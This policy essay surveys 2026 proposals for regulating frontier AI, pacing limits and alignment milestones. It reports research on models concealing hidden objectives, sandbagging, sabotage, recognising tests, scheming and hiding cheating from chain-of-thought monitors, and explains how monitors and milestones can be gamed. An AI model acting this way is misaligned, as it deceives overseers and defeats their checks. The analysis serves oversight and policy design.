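The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a federal version of the state laws, with outside verification and emergency powers. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The House sent it to two committees, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by 9 September. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

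Like SB 53, the bill would require developers to publish and follow a framework, which they would update if they saw fit. Unlike SB 53, it would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set minimum requirements for these frameworks and review them every year. The Under Secretary could tighten the requirements as alignment methods improved, but would not have to. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office calls the rulemaking power "narrow", so a court might not allow it to cover research milestones.

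The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation. This requirement would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. At least every six months, the verifier would report on whether the developer's safeguards were adequate and recommend corrections.

The bill's clearest duty to improve applies to these verifiers. To get a licence, they must explain how their methods will "keep pace" with changes in model development, and they lose it if technology makes those methods obsolete. Fathom, which supports the bill, argues that competition will lead verifiers to improve their methods without Congress writing a particular test into law. Better tests would also put pressure on developers by exposing weak alignment. But developers would choose their own verifiers, so competition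 might also reward the most lenient ones.

California's SB 813 relied on a similar idea. As introduced in 2025, it would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers with a certificate some protection in lawsuits over harm. It would not have rewarded developers for improving beyond what their certifier required.

Under the FRONTIER Act, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This could indirectly force progress on alignment, because if models became more dangerous and alignment methods stayed the same, a verifier should eventually find the safeguards inadequate. However, the test gets easier to pass as models become more useful. If one model's expected benefits were worth $50 billion and its successor's were worth $100 billion, the successor could pass with twice the expected harm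 and no better safeguards.

The bill would fine developers that fail to hire a verifier, give it access or respond to its reports. It lists no fine for failing to make a recommended correction, although regulations might add one. As a stronger measure, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Provisional orders would expire after 45 days and final ones after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. These orders would be better suited to a crisis than to slow alignment research, because a developer could fall further behind on alignment every year without posing a risk that anyone could show to be imminent.

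### What Anthropic and OpenAI propose

The Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026), a proposal for governments released in June, would have developers publish a risk report at least every six months and an independent evaluator review it. The report would describe how the models' capabilities have changed since the previous one and what safeguards are in place. It would not have to show whether the developer has become better at aligning its models. A regulator could fairly easily require reports to include this, and over several reports it would show whether alignment methods are keeping up with capabilities.

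Anthropic also sets out ways to block dangerous models. Under one option, if a developer's own assessment or an independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards, an agency could ban the developer from releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem. If the fix required new alignment research, the developer would have to make progress on that research before releasing another model, but it could still train models and use them internally. Dario Amodei's November outline would also let the government block risky training.

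OpenAI's earlier blueprint, from June, was weaker on this point. It proposed a mandatory government evaluation before release, but the evaluator could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluation missed its deadline. Khan (2026) therefore concludes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that the government had the staff and tools to keep up with them.

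In September, OpenAI asked Congress to require "alignment-evaluation gates" before deployment, monitoring for misalignment, and prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls. It also endorsed the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, the first time it had supported a federal mandate of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

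The effect of requiring an evaluation before release depends on the pass mark, and The Next Web's account of the proposals doesn't mention one. If developers only had to run the evaluation, they could release a model whatever the result. If they had to pass a fixed test, they might do so with current methods and then stop improving those methods. Developers would have to keep making progress only if the test became harder as models became more capable.

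### Who should set the standards

On 16 September, ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to Senate leaders. They asked that any AI law "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards. They cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts, and argued that under voluntary transparency, companies decide how much to disclose. They also wanted independent audits to be mandatory and states to be free to go further than Congress. The FRONTIER Act would meet the demand for audits but bar states from adding their own rules on frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting.

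A government that sets the standards can raise them over time, although the letter does not call for this. Under a law like SB 53, each company decides whether to raise its own standards.

Others think the science is not ready for such rules. Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control, and that OpenAI's blueprint would have a government centre develop one with the companies it measures. Khan does not oppose binding rules but warns Congress against overriding state laws before federal tests exist. The lack of an agreed measure would affect a progress obligation more than a reporting rule, because a milestone needs a test. The first milestone could therefore be to develop a working test.

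Another worry is that regulation will protect the largest companies. The Next Web notes that established labs already do everything on OpenAI's September list, while a smaller company might have to build a new department to comply. Khan compares audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to enter the frontier. High thresholds would help, and the FRONTIER Act's strictest tier would apply only to companies that have already spent $10 billion. A progress obligation could also help smaller rivals if it required leading developers to publish the alignment methods they used to meet each milestone.

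President Trump can also veto any federal bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that Trump remained opposed to regulation. Members of the Congress elected in November have shown more interest in strict rules, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects Trump to veto them and argues for light-touch legislation instead.

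## Proposals to tie AI capability limits to alignment milestones

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers agree on a level of capability and not pass it until they can understand and monitor their models better. This comes closer than any other proposal of that autumn to requiring progress on alignment, because only such progress would lift the limit. Other proposals would slow developers for a fixed time, restrict how much they spend on making models more capable, or stop them altogether.

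People in the field call all of these proposals "pacing". Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what the word would mean in practice, and warns that if nobody works out a mechanism now, policymakers will adopt a flawed one later. The proposals differ most in what would end the restriction.

| Proposal | What it restricts | What ends the restriction |
|---|---|---|
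| Common limits | Training models that score above an agreed level | A milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour |
| Waiting period | Using a new model to help build later ones | 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decides |
| Cap on research computing | The share of computing power that goes to making models more capable | A more durable policy |
| Safety spending quota | The share of research money that goes to anything other than safety | Nothing |
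| Halt | Large training runs and some AI research | Confidence that development can continue safely |

### How a limit on pretraining loss would work

A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen before, and a lower loss means better predictions. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each correct token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 25% would have a loss of 1.39, and one that gave 50% would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity expresses the same thing as the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing between, which would be four in the first case and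 two in the second.

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that a model's intelligence comes mainly from pretraining and that most other training methods only harness it. He published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI admits the sample is small, so the exact rate is uncertain.

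Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" as the loss on this sample falls from 0.70 to 0.68, though he does not know what they will be. At the recent rate a developer would cross that range in about seven weeks. At the old rate it would have taken about eleven months. He also expects models to get better at recognising tests and the main methods of auditing alignment to get worse. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the passage in which he sets out his remedy:

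1. Developers agree on a first limit, using loss "and other measurements" that they can track across companies.
2. They also agree what concretely they must achieve before anyone goes beyond it.
3. Once they have achieved it, they set the next limit and its milestone.

Pachocki gives one example of a milestone, a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Today's models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers check it for signs of bad intentions. Developers try not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything there. In his September essay, Pachocki reported that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, which developers do have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets them do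 more without written reasoning.

That last problem is a good argument for using loss as the limit. As loss falls, models can do more without it appearing in their written reasoning, which makes monitoring that reasoning less effective. A limit on loss would slow this trend.

"A successor" is far from an enforceable milestone. It has no date, test or pass mark, so a developer could build a new monitor and declare it a successor. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that Pachocki does not say who would judge whether a successor qualifies. OpenAI staff replied to early critics that he was not making a specific proposal. It is reasonable for a first sketch to leave these details open, but they determine whether a limit would force any progress.

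In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman raises a more basic objection. He argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. If he is right, developers would either stop at the first limit indefinitely or pass it on weak evidence. A milestone narrower than "safe to resume", such as catching a set share of planted flaws, could avoid this, but developers would then pass the limit without knowing that doing so was safe.

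### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the idea and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve in return. He calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

It also has an advantage over the computing power used in training, which many existing rules rely on. Kaplan discloses that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. California's SB 53 counts a model as a frontier model only above that figure, so a limit set at the same threshold would not have applied to some of the year's most capable models.

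A regulator could use a rolling threshold that falls as training methods improve. If the computing power needed to train an equally capable model halved each year, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have to fall to 5 × 10^25 after one year and 2.5 × 10^25 after two. But the regulator would need to know how fast the methods were improving, and companies rarely publish that. A threshold based on a measure of the model itself would not require the regulator to estimate this rate.

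Kaplan's doubts are about using loss as the basis for a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), sets out his three objections.

Loss does not measure anything a model learns after pretraining. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as coding and gets rewards for doing them well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

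Developers could also easily game the limit by changing their training in ways that raise the model's loss without making it less capable. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a company trains a very capable model never to produce the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its measured perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. Auditors would notice that, and they could catch subtler tricks by reading the training code and data, or by briefly retraining the model to bring out hidden abilities. But some changes are hard to classify. For example, a company might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, even if this also raised its loss.

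Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of environments in which its models practise tasks, and it has evidence that faulty environments contributed to recent incidents. This objection is the most worrying of the three for a progress obligation, because the limit could make models harder to align before the alignment milestone was reached.

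Besides loss, Kaplan would track how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. His disagreement with Pachocki is smaller than it sounds, because Pachocki had already allowed for other measurements and had listed progress outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his own idea.

Evasion of monitoring is the most useful of Kaplan's additions, since it depends on the monitor as well as the model. Suppose developers were not allowed to train any model that got more than 5% of planted misbehaviour past its monitors. A company that wanted to train a stronger model would first need better monitors, which it could start building without anyone's permission. The measure would have to cope with models that deliberately do badly on the test.

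### Progress that builds up behind the limit

A company that cannot train a stronger model can still discover better ways to train one. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic worries about this happening under a limit on pretraining, and Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang. The unused methods could leak or be stolen. If developers lifted the limit or one of them broke it, capability could quickly return close to its original trend.

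Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because they think the delay is worth having even if some of it is later lost, and that improving a crude standard is easier than starting with none. They would prefer a version that also restricted research into pretraining methods.

An overhang would matter more under a milestone than they suggest, because meeting the milestone only shows that alignment methods work on models near the limit. If the next model were several steps stronger, auditors would be relying on a test they had passed against a much weaker model. Pachocki's series of limits would help, as long as each milestone allowed only a small step before the next one applied.

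### Waiting periods

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would base limits on time. In September he proposed a three-step plan in which companies would accept embedded evaluators, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. In November he outlined legislation that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models.

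*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes that clause. It would bar a developer that had trained a significantly more capable model from using that model to improve future frontier models for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. An agency could extend the period substantially. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version as an experiment.

The wait would probably add less time than Amodei wants. He has written that even "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) added the rule to a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delay is longer than the wait, presumably because each generation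 of AI models helps to build the next. It is still short because researchers can keep using the best AI model that has already completed its wait, which is only slightly behind the newest one.

Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are the middle values of very wide ranges. He assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is not much evidence that either is right. If new models speed up research less than the modelling assumes, a wait would achieve less, but there would also be less need for one.

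For alignment, the bigger drawback is that the waiting period ends on schedule whatever the developer does. A company could spend the 60 days on marketing instead of studying its new model and still put the model to work on day 61. If an evaluator finds in the second week that the model deceives its testers, the waiting period does not require anyone to fix the problem. Other parts of Amodei's outline would have to do that, such as mandatory risk assessments and the government's power to block a model.

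Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei comes closer to proposing a milestone. Lifland quotes him as favouring a rule that blocks models above certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Legislators would have to specify which improvements count, or each decision would depend on an argument between the company and the agency. Lifland supports giving the government power to block models, but he expects contested judgement calls because the science of assessing these risks is immature.

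A fairly small change could turn a waiting period into a progress obligation. The law could end the wait after 60 days only if the model has also passed an agreed alignment test run by independent auditors. The delay would then give the auditors time to do the test properly, which Anthropic found it often lacked under its old policy.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, describe a stricter relative of the wait, which they call a freeze. Developers could not use any model above a chosen level of capability for AI research, however long ago they had trained it. A freeze needs a condition for ending it, and an alignment milestone would be an obvious candidate.

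### Quotas for computing power and money

Some researchers would rather control the resources companies put into research than judge its results. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their illustration, a company uses 64% of its computing power to make models more capable and 4% for other research, including safety. A cap on the share used for capabilities research would push the company to move computing power towards safety research and serving customers. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the rapid phase of AI-driven progress by a year.

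That is a much longer delay than a 60-day wait, but Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely not enough and want governments to use the time to negotiate something more durable. elifland and romeo consider a cap about as good as a waiting period or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more effect later.

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. This proposal would set a minimum for safety spending rather than a limit on capabilities.

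Such quotas suit a problem with no known solution because a company can always fund research but can't promise a discovery by a set date. However, a company could spend the full third every year and learn nothing useful, a limitation of any measure of inputs.

A quota also depends on a definition of safety research, which is hard to write. Pachocki observes that progress on alignment has been closely tied to progress in AI generally. One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It was both an advance in alignment and key to training the first AI assistants, so a company could have charged the whole cost to either budget. OpenAI's dispute over its 20% pledge is an example of the arguments that can follow when nobody has settled the definition in advance.

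The two approaches could work together. A quota would require the company to fund the research, and a capability limit would give the company a reason to want the research to succeed.

### A halt until alignment is solved

A 2025 draft international agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would restrict the scale of AI training and ban some kinds of research. These limits would stay in place until development could proceed without catastrophic risk, which is a very demanding condition. Existing AI services could continue. Because the parties would not trust each other, they would track AI chips and check how they were used.

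Lifland, who sees similar urgency, would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would let American companies resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing. He doubts that researchers could learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence in just a year or two, even with AI's help. He thinks this requires many years of slowdown, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that a domestic rule would probably not be enough.

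Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that careful companies can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this last point more than he argues for it. The criticism is fair, and it also applies to any confident estimate of how many years alignment will take. Milestones are attractive partly because people who disagree about how hard alignment is can agree to the same condition and expect to meet it at different times.

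Pachocki sees the need for defence as the best reason to keep training much smarter models quickly. AI systems are becoming superhuman at breaking into computers, and he thinks little time is left to use the best available models to secure critical systems. He adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness.

Halting could also slow alignment research. Monitoring a model's written reasoning became possible only after companies had built models that reason in writing, so if development had halted in 2022, researchers could not have studied this method. This supports letting developers increase capabilities in small steps, with tests in between, but it hardly justifies developing as fast as possible. Researchers also still have plenty of unexplained behaviour to study in existing models.

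### Regulatory capture and competition with China

Pachocki and Amodei both help to run companies that their own rules would govern, so people may suspect that the rules would favour those companies. The choice of measure could favour one company even if nobody intended it. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models break text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose that two equally good models each have a total loss of 1.4 on a certain word. If one model treats the word as a single token and the other splits it in two, their losses per token are 1.4 and 0.7. Under a rule that limited how low loss per token could go, the company with the second model would have to stop much earlier.

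Measuring loss per character would largely remove this bias, which OpenAI staff agreed was easy to adjust for. But Davidmanheim objects that the other companies should not have to explain why a rule needs changing to be fair to them. OpenAI also took its test sample from its own code. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could quite easily build a shared dataset for all the companies, and it seems a regulator should insist on at least that.

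A limit at the frontier would generally be a poor way to protect the leading companies, because it would stop them first and let smaller rivals catch up. Amodei also wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states can mostly exceed, and says that complying with it should not shield companies from lawsuits. A company trying to capture its regulator would more likely ask for the opposite. The danger is greater if companies write the limits among themselves, because they could quietly set each one just above what they already planned to build. They might also face antitrust lawsuits, as carmakers did in 1969 over an alleged agreement to delay emission controls.

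A harder objection to answer is that if American developers must stop at a limit and Chinese ones need not, Chinese companies could catch up and then pass the limit. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that a domestic slowdown would slow China too. Chinese companies learn partly by training on the output of American models, so weaker American models would give them less to learn from, and the algorithms they could steal would be worse. This is probably true while China is behind, but the argument fails once Chinese developers draw level. An overhang would also weaken it, because American companies would be accumulating methods worth stealing.

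Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to hold China back, mainly by restricting the supply of advanced chips, and that it has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees. The US and Chinese governments have also taken a small step toward cooperation by beginning to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

These replies support a fixed delay better than they support a milestone. Legislators can compare a four-month delay with their best estimate of the American lead, but nobody can say in advance how long a milestone will take. A law could let developers pass the limit if a foreign rival did so first. That would protect the lead, but it would also release developers from the alignment work when competition was most intense. Anthropic's old policy had a similar exception that applied when rivals lacked equivalent safeguards. Without an international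 agreement, a national milestone would probably need to be reachable within the length of the lead.

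## Possible alignment milestones and how they could be gamed

A duty to make progress needs milestones that a company can clearly pass or fail. Alignment research offers at least four candidates: finding flaws that someone planted in a model, reducing bad behaviour in tests, keeping a model's written reasoning honest, and correctly predicting how new models will behave. All four are surrogate measures, like the extra heartbeats in the CAST trial, so a company could improve its score without making its models safer.

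| Milestone | What it measures | What a pass would show | How a company could pass without real progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted-flaw test | Share of planted flaws that auditors find | Auditors can find flaws of that kind | Plant flaws that are easy to find |
| Less bad behaviour | How often a model misbehaves in tests | The model usually behaves well when tested | Train a model that recognises the tests |
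| Readable reasoning | Share of misbehaviour that the model admits in its reasoning | Monitors can still learn a lot from the reasoning | Count suspicious words, then train the model not to write them |
| Registered predictions | Whether forecasts about a new model come true | The developer understands the behaviour well enough to forecast it | Make vague or easy forecasts |

### Planted-flaw tests

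In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to please the automated grader that scored its answers, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that tried to work out the objective succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

A human team can play this game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) used AI agents as auditors instead, including on the model from the original game. Agents can start each attempt with no memory of the last, so researchers can measure how often the agents succeed and which tools help them.

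Sheshadri and colleagues extended the idea to 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The investigator made at least one correct guess in 35.5% of runs when it used only ordinary chat. The best extra tool, which used another AI system to write many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examine a model's internal workings generally helped less.

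A regulator could require a score like this to rise every year, but the score depends heavily on who sets the test. In ordinary chat, the investigator identified an unusual concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with users' mistakes in only 17 of 64. The way researchers planted the behaviour also mattered. Averaged across the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and been trained harder not to confess. A company could therefore more than double its score by planting flaws in the way that is easier to detect, without improving its auditors.

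All 56 models had something to hide, so the investigator never risked accusing a harmless one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at the UK's AI Security Institute in which auditors examined five models, two of which would deliberately do badly on certain tests. The auditors classified only one model correctly, and most of their errors were false alarms, since they accused all three harmless models. When they were also allowed to retrain the models, they classified two correctly.

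Anthropic's auditors did better on an easier problem, detecting saboteurs that had not been trained to hide what they were doing. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an AI agent caught three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones.

The main doubt about all these tests is whether planted flaws resemble the ones that arise by accident. Researchers usually plant a flaw by briefly training a finished model further on one subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) found that this leaves marks inside the model even when processing unrelated text. An AI investigator that could see those marks was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject of the extra training as one that could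 only chat with the model, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. A flaw that developed gradually throughout training might leave no such marks.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) tested this by planting the same harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes or a fixation on submarines, in several ways. The researchers adjusted the training so that the models showed each quirk about equally often. The quirks still varied greatly in how easy they were to find from the models' internal workings. They were often hardest to find when the researchers mixed them into the model's normal training, which is probably closer to how a natural flaw would arise. The models were very small, so the size of the effect may differ in frontier models.

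Planting a flaw can also make it harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 models that other researchers had released with hidden decision rules. The planting had made the models worse at conversation and made their reasoning look unnatural. When Wang and colleagues retrained the models more gently, those that recovered the most general ability tended to become easier to read with one common interpretability tool. Taylor and colleagues add that deliberate training may produce models harder to catch than ones that go wrong by accident.

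A regulator therefore can't know in advance whether a planted-flaw score is too high or too low. A pass would show only that auditors can find certain kinds of flaw, planted in certain ways, in models of about that capability. That is still more than a developer can show by reporting that its auditors found nothing. To make the score harder to game, someone other than the developer should choose the flaws and use several planting methods, with a separate score for each.

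### Less bad behaviour in tests

Another obvious milestone would require a model to lie, cheat or sabotage less often in tests. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. According to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini in tests unlike those used in training. These roughly thirtyfold reductions would have met almost any milestone for this kind of behaviour.

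However, the models also became more likely to recognise when they were being tested, which can reduce bad behaviour during tests without changing what they would do elsewhere. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect emissions tests, but a model may learn to detect alignment tests without anyone intending it.

This can happen before a developer does any safety training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, looked at an earlier stage of o3's training, which was meant only to make the model more capable. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which o3 said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though it had not been trained on alignment tests.

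Their results also show that measured progress depends on the choice of test. In one scenario, where the model was under pressure to falsify a log, bad behaviour fell from 95.2% late in that stage to 0.7% in the released model. Reasoning about who might be watching or grading fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, but the researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing such thoughts down. In another scenario, where a high score would have unwelcome consequences for the model, deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. A company that could choose which scenario counted as its milestone would choose the first.

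Newer models tend to be better at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records came from tests and which from real use. Each model's score was how often it would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

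Models don't always behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a 2026 finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) made Anthropic's automated coding audits more realistic by using instructions, tools and code from real deployments. The average realism score rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of cheating did not change significantly. This is mildly reassuring, although models may still have been able to recognise the more realistic audits.

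A model may notice that it is being tested without saying so, so regulators can't solve the problem by discarding the tests in which it says it noticed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that six open models internally distinguished tests from ordinary conversations. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign that it had noticed, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers would contain one. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of one frontier model because the model so often said it was being tested.

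Even a model that never thinks about tests can behave well for the wrong reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the earlier example of an AI system that learned to play a game in which the coin it had to collect was always at the right-hand end. The system learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, so its score was perfect until someone moved the coin.

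A low rate of bad behaviour is therefore better as a minimum condition than as a measure of progress. A model that often sabotages work in a test should not pass unless the developer can show that the test was misleading. But if no sabotage occurs, the model may be safe, or it may just be producing the behaviour its testers want to see.

### Readable reasoning

A milestone could also require models to admit in their written reasoning when they cheat. This would help protect chain-of-thought monitoring, at least until developers have the successor Pachocki wants.

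Google learned by accident how easily training can spoil it. In a small training run, separate from any production model, a penalty for cheating on tasks was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the result in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

- The model used words associated with cheating 61% less often.
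- Signs of cheating in its finished solutions rose by 26%.
- The share of cheating that it did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If cheating rose about as much as the signs of it did, unmentioned cheating roughly quadrupled. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a similar run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. This was one small run, but *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives it as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

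A law that required fewer suspicious statements in models' reasoning would reward this mistake, and Google's run would have passed easily. In a better test, reviewers would first look for cheating in the model's code, then check whether the model had admitted it in its reasoning. The share of cheating that the model admitted fell from 88.8% to 63.6%, so a pass mark of 85% would have caught the problem.

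Companies could game this version too, by training a model to confess constantly. When Sheshadri and colleagues adjusted their models' internal workings to make them more honest, the models often admitted to faults they did not have, which misled the investigator. The test would need to include honest work and count false confessions against the model.

Words can also change their meaning during training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that o3 increasingly used "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be checking or grading it outside the scenario. They had to read a lot of the model's reasoning by hand to notice this. An automatic monitor that searched for words such as "test" or "cheat" would have missed it.

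A model that can control what it writes in its reasoning is a greater concern, because it could leave things out when doing so helped it. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any current model, but that nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark for measuring it did not yet exist. Developers should have to measure this control as well as the share of cheating that their models admit.

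Passing would show that monitors could still learn a lot from the model's reasoning on tasks like those in the test, but on easier tasks a model might not need to write down its plan. The result would also hold only until the next significant round of training, so the developer would have to repeat the test often.

### Predictions registered in advance

A developer that understood its models should be able to predict what a new one will do. It could file a prediction with a regulator before testing the model, and outsiders could then check whether it came true. The prediction might come from interpretability research or from a theory of how training shapes behaviour.

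For example, a company might find a feature in its current model that seems to cause cheating. Before testing the next model, the company could predict that the model will cheat on 10–15% of a new set of tasks, and on fewer than 3% if researchers switch off the equivalent feature. The regulator would choose the tasks after the company had filed its prediction. If both figures were right, they would be good evidence that the company had found at least part of the cause.

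There is much less evidence for this milestone than for the other three, because alignment researchers rarely register their plans in advance. Navaie wants this to become normal in the field and registered a plan for his own survey of alignment papers. The plan requires at least 30 papers and two people to code them, so anyone can see that his pilot only partly carries it out. A company's registered plan would likewise let outsiders see where its work differed from the plan.

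Research on planted flaws shows why predictions need to be checked on new models. Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated material into the training mostly removed the traces that planting leaves. One could reasonably have predicted from this that mixing makes planted flaws harder to find, but Szablewski and colleagues found an inconsistent effect when they compared mixed and unmixed training across other quirks, models and tools. Minder and colleagues had warned that other problems might remain, so this does not count against their work, but a regulator would have been wrong to treat their first result as a settled fact about AI models.

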